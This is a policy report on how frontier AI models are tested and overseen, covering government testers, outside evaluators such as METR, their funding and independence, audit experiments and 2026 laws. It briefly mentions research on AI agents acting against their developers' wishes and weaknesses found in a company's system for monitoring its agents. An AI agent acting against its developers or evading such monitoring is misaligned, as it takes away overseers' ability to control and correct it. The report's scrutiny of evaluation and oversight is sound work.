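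The public also can't see the rules for the new process. On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview.

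### The case for secret testing

Publishing a test of a model's weapons knowledge can help an attacker, because the questions reveal which steps are hardest. Publishing results can also be dangerous, since attackers who learn from officials that a model can break into a widely used system might attack that system before engineers fix the flaw.

Secret tests also stay useful for longer because companies can't train on questions they have never seen. A model's low score is more convincing when its developer didn't know the questions in advance.

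The Congressional Research Service adds that early review gives agencies time to find weaknesses before a model is widely available. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems creates a target for hackers.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and sometimes the scores, but much weaker reasons to hide the procedure, which the White House has declined to publish even though it isn't classified. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for the procedure on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for giving access to models, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that Congress can't properly oversee programmes without seeing their terms or the legal authority for them.

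Eight days later, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. More than two dozen groups from the left and the right signed it, according to Semafor. The administration later declined to give Protect Democracy key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

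The government could publish some conclusions at little risk. OpenAI had already announced that it rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks and had published many of the scores. If officials had stated only whether their tests supported that rating, legislators would have known whether someone outside the company agreed with it, and attackers would have learned almost nothing new.

Congress could also receive the full results in confidence. Its intelligence committees already oversee the NSA and hear classified evidence in closed sessions, but the order doesn't require anyone to send them test results. Even if it did, a senator who learned in a closed session that officials had missed a serious danger couldn't tell voters about it, or ask a scientist without a security clearance whether the tests were sound.

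### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work with a larger budget. The government set it up in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, without an Act of Parliament. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, so it can't force a developer to provide a model or delay a release.

AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year federal loan. It estimates that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. By either comparison, the British institute spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

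OpenAI's model report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer, which takes this as a sign that the UK institute is better at testing. The UK institute's extra money and staff make that plausible, but CAISI may also have found problems that nobody published, since its agreements let it report to companies and officials in private.

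These reports let people outside government see some of the institute's findings, but the developer decides which ones to include.

A minister answers to Parliament for the institute. Members of Parliament can ask the minister whether the institute tested a particular model, and a parliamentary committee can invite the institute's officials to give evidence. But no Act created the institute, so it has no statutory duty to send Parliament its test results. The minister can also decline to discuss the results on security grounds.

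The institute also has close ties to the rest of government. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that intercepts communications. Transformer says the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does, and these ties probably help. They could also make the institute's leaders reluctant to publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister.

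### Independence from the president

A laboratory can be independent of the companies it tests and still depend on the government that runs it. The government funds CAISI, so its testers don't lose income if a developer dislikes their results. But the White House can replace CAISI's director and has reportedly stopped its publications.

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. A government tester's ties to a company are a fair concern, although Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so his removal may have been motivated more by that dispute than by a wish to protect CAISI from industry. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned a few months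 later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

The White House then became more involved in CAISI's daily work. In October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November AP, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

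Critics told AP that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Neither AP nor CNA reports a case of this, but outsiders would struggle to notice one while CAISI wasn't publishing.

The democratic argument for White House control is that voters elect the president, so they would have less influence over a testing agency that ignored the president. Closer ties could also bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, as its defenders told AP. CAISI had little influence when it was further from the White House, and Transformer describes it as peripheral to the government's decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6.

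But voters can hold the president responsible for those decisions only if they know what the tests showed. Members of Congress, who are also elected, can't check the president's judgement if the only government scientists who have tested a model report only to the White House.

An agency can publish its test results while remaining in the executive branch. AP compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. Like CAISI, it is a federal agency under the president.

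The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the benchmarking under Order 14409. These centres have secure facilities and AI experts, and they don't rely on developers for money. Their involvement would address the complaint that the NSA sets and applies its own standard. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, so they would be less independent of the officials whose work they were checking than of OpenAI.

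Congress could make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI or ignore its role by writing its duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would do this and raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, still only about a quarter of British spending. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. To learn what CAISI finds, legislators would also need a rule requiring it to send them its evaluations, including those that the White House would rather keep private.

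## Who chooses, pays and admits outside evaluators

CAISI's scientists depend on the White House. Most other outside evaluators work for private organisations and depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal company records.

A developer can influence an evaluation by controlling who does it, who pays for it, what the evaluator can see and publish, and whether the evaluator is invited back. Each of these can bias the result even if everyone involved is honest.

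### The evaluators in 2026

The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers could lose control of their most capable AI agents. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, and Transluce are also small.

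For-profit companies are entering the field too. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. The consulting company Accenture, which is much larger, agreed in September to evaluate Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. If they spent $2 billion evenly over that period, METR's $71 million would equal about two months of their spending.

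Demand for outside evaluators has grown faster than the supply. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give them the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised something similar. Six METR employees, roughly one in eight of its full-time staff, now work inside Anthropic. Teams of that size at eight companies would need nearly everyone METR employs.

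### Choosing the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which worries some experts, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Honest evaluators can reach different results because they use different methods. Suppose one counts a cyberattack as successful only if the model needs no hints, while another allows hints because a real attacker might supply them. They test the same model and report success rates of 5% and 20%. If extra safeguards apply from 10%, the developer determines whether they apply when it picks the evaluator. It may do this unintentionally, by preferring the team whose methods resemble its own.

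A developer can also choose a specialist. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This is a sensible choice, but the review won't cover cyberattacks.

Personal ties raise a further concern. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

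METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. One member of its team at Anthropic declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

METR's published criticism is better evidence of its independence than any policy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were broad. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have published this criticism. But METR's record can't show whether another evaluator would have been harsher.

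### Paying the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors who publish an unfavourable report face the question of whether they will stop getting business. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, fears that evaluators who rely on large AI companies for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff".

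Most of this pressure would affect small decisions. When a test gives an ambiguous result, an evaluator can spend another week investigating or accept the harmless explanation. An evaluator hoping for a second contract might accept the harmless explanation a little more often without noticing.

The size of the budget also affects how much a test can rule out. If each attempt at a dangerous task costs $1,000 in computing and staff time, a run of failures long enough to rule out success rates above 3% costs about $100,000, and one long enough to rule out rates above 0.1% costs about $3 million. The evaluator could accurately report "no successes" in both cases, so a developer that pays for a small test may get a more reassuring report than the evidence justifies.

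Anthropic pays Accenture directly because, it said, the work is important and urgent. It acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and it thinks that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty's testers found a serious problem with Claude, they could damage a product that their parent company, Accenture, helps to sell. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. This is plausible, but Accenture gets that knowledge from the same work that creates its conflict of interest.

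On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that, to be independent, an embedded evaluator should not belong to or answer to a frontier AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Four weeks later, Anthropic published its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

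Donors pay for most of METR's work. They include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, according to METR. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model use, which would otherwise be expensive. Donations bring their own pressure, since donors who give because they fear AI might prefer alarming results, but a developer can't threaten to cut off that funding.

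### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on how selection and payment affect auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a trial there with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010, which they describe in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year. The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the results were unreliable.

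The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. The other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor's work | Nobody | Engineering college staff, who repeated a random 20% of readings |
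| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. At the old price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings.

The researchers also measured pollution independently at plants under both systems, to check the auditors' figures against more reliable ones. Under the old system, 29% of audit reports wrongly showed pollution below the legal limit. For particulate matter (dust and soot), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but 59% did. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just under the limit, when only 19% were.

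Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a reduction of that size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants.

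A second part of the trial tested whether more government inspections would help. Retired staff of the regulator visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice. The regulator then cited those plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis the plants did not cut pollution significantly. Duflo and colleagues think the threat of penalties was still too distant.

### Applying the results to AI

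J-PAL's researchers think reforms like these would probably work in other kinds of auditing, because almost everywhere the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture follows the same pattern, and AI developers also have thresholds they would like to stay below.

Payment might affect findings less in AI evaluation than in the Gujarat audits. Some of those auditors apparently reported readings they had never taken. Evaluators like METR publish their methods and rely on a good reputation, so they probably start from a much higher level of honesty. Nobody has compared AI evaluators who work for a developer with others who test the same model independently, so the effect of payment on their findings has not been measured.

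Errors in AI evaluations are also harder to detect than errors in those audits. The auditors and the people who checked them used the same instruments and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings suggested a false report. But two competent AI teams can get different results because one writes better instructions for the model. A second team could still repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests, using the same model version and software. That would catch careless work and selective reporting, but not a badly designed test.

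Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of qualified evaluators. If only two teams can test a model's biological abilities, choosing between them at random gives the developer less control but barely widens the range of judgements.

The Gujarat trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Legislators who copy only one part of the reform, such as paying evaluators from a central fund while developers still pick them, might achieve little.

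The new system improved behaviour partly because the regulator could punish plants. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers of AI can't change what companies do unless other tools back them up. She cites the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation.

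Gujarat's plants were also legally required to undergo an audit. Their auditors could measure emissions at the chimney, whereas an AI evaluator often needs the developer's data, software and staff to learn anything important.

### Granting access

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV:

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish |
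|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Its findings without approval, though Anthropic can redact them and the evaluator can object publicly |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as tier 2 |

SecureBio is in tier 1 and METR is in tier 3. METR's six staff have company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

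An earlier METR project shows how an evaluator's access affects what it can conclude. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment.

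*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

Midway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding, and the figure might have reflected well on the company. But legislators who want to know whether safety work is keeping pace with faster progress now have an outside estimate of the progress but not of the safety work.

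### Editing and withholding the findings

METR published its estimate on 5 November. Most of the team estimated progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main measure of progress was a combined score on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly sped up, and 2.9 would mean that Anthropic was making nearly three years of its earlier progress in one.

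METR narrowed this range partly with evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgement about which part of the range is right.

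Anthropic's own report had also left readers with a misleading impression. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of progress. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa. From that version's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

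Anthropic's acceleration estimate of 1.97 is consistent with "not yet by a factor of two", and the company thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader of the public report could easily have imagined 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

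Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR worries about.

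That argument doesn't apply to officials or legislators who read the evidence in confidence, since they don't build competing models. The secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, as McCandlish acknowledged, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is for safety.

Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Early in 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

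A right to approve publication gives a developer more control than a right to redact. Suppose tier 1 evaluators complete ten reviews, six favourable and four unfavourable. The developer approves all the favourable ones and two of the others, perhaps because it honestly disputes the rest. The public then sees eight reviews, and the unfavourable share falls from 40% to 25% even though every published review is accurate. Nobody has reported that Anthropic has blocked a review this way, and SecureBio has already published one about an earlier risk report.

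Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and can make only narrow redactions.

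### Ending the relationship

Developers may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a critical report. METR acknowledged in its November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

When developers choose their own evaluators, their rehiring decisions can affect what the public learns even if they don't punish anyone. In a hypothetical pool, 100 strict evaluators report a serious problem in 40% of their reviews, and 100 lenient ones do so in 10%. Each year, developers rehire every evaluator who gave a clean review but only half of those who gave a critical one. The strict group then loses 20% of its members a year and the lenient group 5%. After five years, about 33 strict evaluators and 77 lenient ones remain. The share of reviews that report a serious problem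 has fallen from 25% to 19%, although the models are no safer and no evaluator has changed its standards.

Developers also control whether their own staff can talk to evaluators. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

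The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak and Balesni believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators.

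Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about which documents staff may share, and the researchers could have broken it while trying to give METR what it needed. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the policy and the messages. Either way, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may now tell evaluators less, and METR would have no record of what they withheld.

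OpenAI said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. Critical findings about the company have also continued to appear. According to METR's *Updates*, on 22 October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published several weaknesses they had found in three weeks of testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

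METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would help if the developer didn't know who said what, but in a small team it could often guess.

### When the company employs the checkers

Aviation has a longer history of letting companies check their own products. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

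The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees. They acted on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing selected them, paid them and managed their careers.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

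The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the respondents with delegated duties, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Many of them could have worked carefully and still hesitated to raise a concern that might delay the aircraft.

Delegation had also weakened the FAA's ability to check Boeing's work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

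The comparison with AI is limited because METR's staff don't work for Anthropic and no agency has given them official duties. CAISI also can't block or withdraw a model the way the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft or ground it after a crash. But even with engineers, detailed standards and decades of experience, the FAA lost track of a critical system once it relied on the company's own people. An agency that has never tested models itself would find it even harder to notice what a developer's evaluators had missed.

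Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and forbids companies to interfere with their work. The law gave the FAA more control over who does the checking, but Boeing still pays those employees.

### Why evaluators need cooperation

A completely independent evaluator might learn very little. If METR had refused to work closely with Anthropic, it could have tested only released models through the public interface. It would not have known how far the unreleased models had advanced, or that the private risk report was less reassuring than the public one.

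According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, and an outsider who watched only product launches would miss that period.

Working closely with a developer can also uncover problems in its safeguards. The weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, for example, were in an internal system that outsiders can't reach. In August OpenAI also brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help explain the Hugging Face attack. They could hardly have reconstructed the attack without the company's records.

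Developers also have reasons to choose evaluators carefully. An incompetent team could raise a false alarm, and a careless one could leak a dangerous model or a method for building one. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

These arguments justify deep access and security checks, but not letting the developer pick the evaluator, set the fee or approve the report. Amodei himself drew a comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The supervisors see confidential records and need the bank's staff to explain them, but the bank can't remove supervisors if it dislikes their findings. Gyges points out that the supervisors have an authority METR lacks.

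## Rules for outside evaluators in laws and agreements

Three state laws, a federal bill and a White House agreement, all from 2026, begin to set rules for outside evaluators. Under all five, developers still choose their evaluators. The rules differ mainly in who else reads the findings and what happens after a bad report.

### Yearly audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to be audited every year on whether they followed the law and their own safety frameworks. The auditor will also examine internal controls, the procedures meant to ensure that staff follow the framework.

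The FRONTIER Act would require similar audits nationwide. The July text from the U.S. House covers companies that have trained a frontier model, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The first audits would be due a year after the bill became law.

Under the bill, the developer could pay the auditor but couldn't make the fee depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest," so a lawyer could argue either way about whether Accenture's work helping businesses use Anthropic's Claude counts as one.

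The auditor could question staff and inspect systems. As in Illinois, it could also see unredacted documents, but the developer could forbid it to take notes. Without notes on hundreds of pages of test logs, an auditor would struggle to defend a critical finding that the developer disputed.

The report would state whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework and explain any departures from it. The auditor would also have to describe its methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It is unclear whether officials could read the redacted parts, because one clause gives the Commerce Department and the attorney general only the redacted version, even on request, while another requires the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

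A developer that broke its own framework could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately, so a 90-day breach could cost up to $90 million. But the auditor, like the one in Illinois, would not judge the framework's quality.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, to assess whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards kept catastrophic risk below the expected benefits. Only developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would need a verifier. The assessment would also cover models that the developer used only internally.

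The process would work like this:

1. An organisation applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its plan sets out its tests and methods, how it would prescribe fixes, how it would keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff.
2. The Under Secretary grants a licence after finding that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
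3. The developer hires one of the licensed verifiers and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. If the developer limits that access in an important way, the verifier describes the limit in its report.
4. The verifier reports at least every six months, and sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommended fixes. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
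6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the verifier sends its report to the developer and officials at the same time, the developer can't ask for a softer version before officials see it. The developer and verifier could still negotiate over a draft, but the verifier would have to certify that the final report left out nothing material.

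The attorney general could also challenge a developer's redactions as excessive, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule. Under the state laws, the developer alone decides what to redact.

Between regular reports, a verifier would have seven days to report that it no longer stood by a favourable finding. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a verifier's results.

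The verifier would not have to approve a model before release. If it reported on 1 January and the developer released a new model on 1 February, the next report might not arrive until 1 July. The verifier could choose to report sooner, or the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment.

The July text would also require the developer to answer the verifier's recommendations, but not to adopt them. It leaves Commerce to write regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until Commerce issued them, a developer could apparently reply on time that it would do very little, receive a signed opinion that this was inadequate, and owe no fine.

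The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. The verifier's use of outdated methods would also be grounds for revocation, as would a finding that models it had verified did not meet the standard.

A verifier could defend itself against that last charge by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

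Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them. But a merely careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

Congress would learn more about the verifiers than about the models. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report to two committees each year on how many verifiers were licensed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. The assessments themselves would go to the Commerce Department, and the public couldn't get them through freedom of information requests. Legislators would have only the redacted versions unless they obtained more from the department.

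### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside evaluators on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

The first, SB 813, sets up a voluntary form of licensing. The signed text gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating verifiers (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier version, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission for AI standards and safety.

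The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and can manage conflicts of interest. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

Each designated verifier will send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes to its governance or funding. But the law doesn't require anyone to tell legislators what a verifier found at a particular company.

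The main benefit of using a verifier is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the court can consider that the model was audited under one of the state's standards, though this doesn't settle the case.

From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, will bar anyone from selling or conducting an audit of compliance with state AI rules without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the register will matter little for frontier models unless a developer commissions an audit voluntarily or California makes audits compulsory.

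Its independence rules are more specific than the FRONTIER Act's. An auditor can't review work that it helped to design, or take on a client if any business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The rule on business relationships would cover a case like Accenture's more clearly than a ban on financial interests would. The auditor also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the client, had an important part in the work under review in the previous 12 months. Reasonable pay from the client doesn't count as a conflict.

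An earlier version of the law barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The final law bars staff from seeking or negotiating such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and seek a job with the client the next day.

Auditors must give their reports to the client but don't have to send the state a copy. They must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. State-licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

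### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes four layers of checks: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that tests them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

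The agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force and names no agency to supervise the companies. It also has no rules on who can be an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results.

Administration officials met with the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

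A company that hired its auditor on the last permitted day would have a month before its committee met. METR needed 11 weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so the committee would be unlikely to have a thorough audit for its first review.

The lack of rules also makes the companies' audits hard to compare. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but National Law Review makes much the same criticism.

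The Accord allows for later legislation, and the administration may want a larger role. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the president's AI task force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force's report is due in early February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the group.

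### How the designs compare

| | Who selects | Who pays | Who licenses | Who reads the report | What a bad report triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | Possible penalty for breaking the law |
| FRONTIER Act audit (bill) | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer in full; public with redactions; unclear for officials | Possible penalty of up to $1 million a day |
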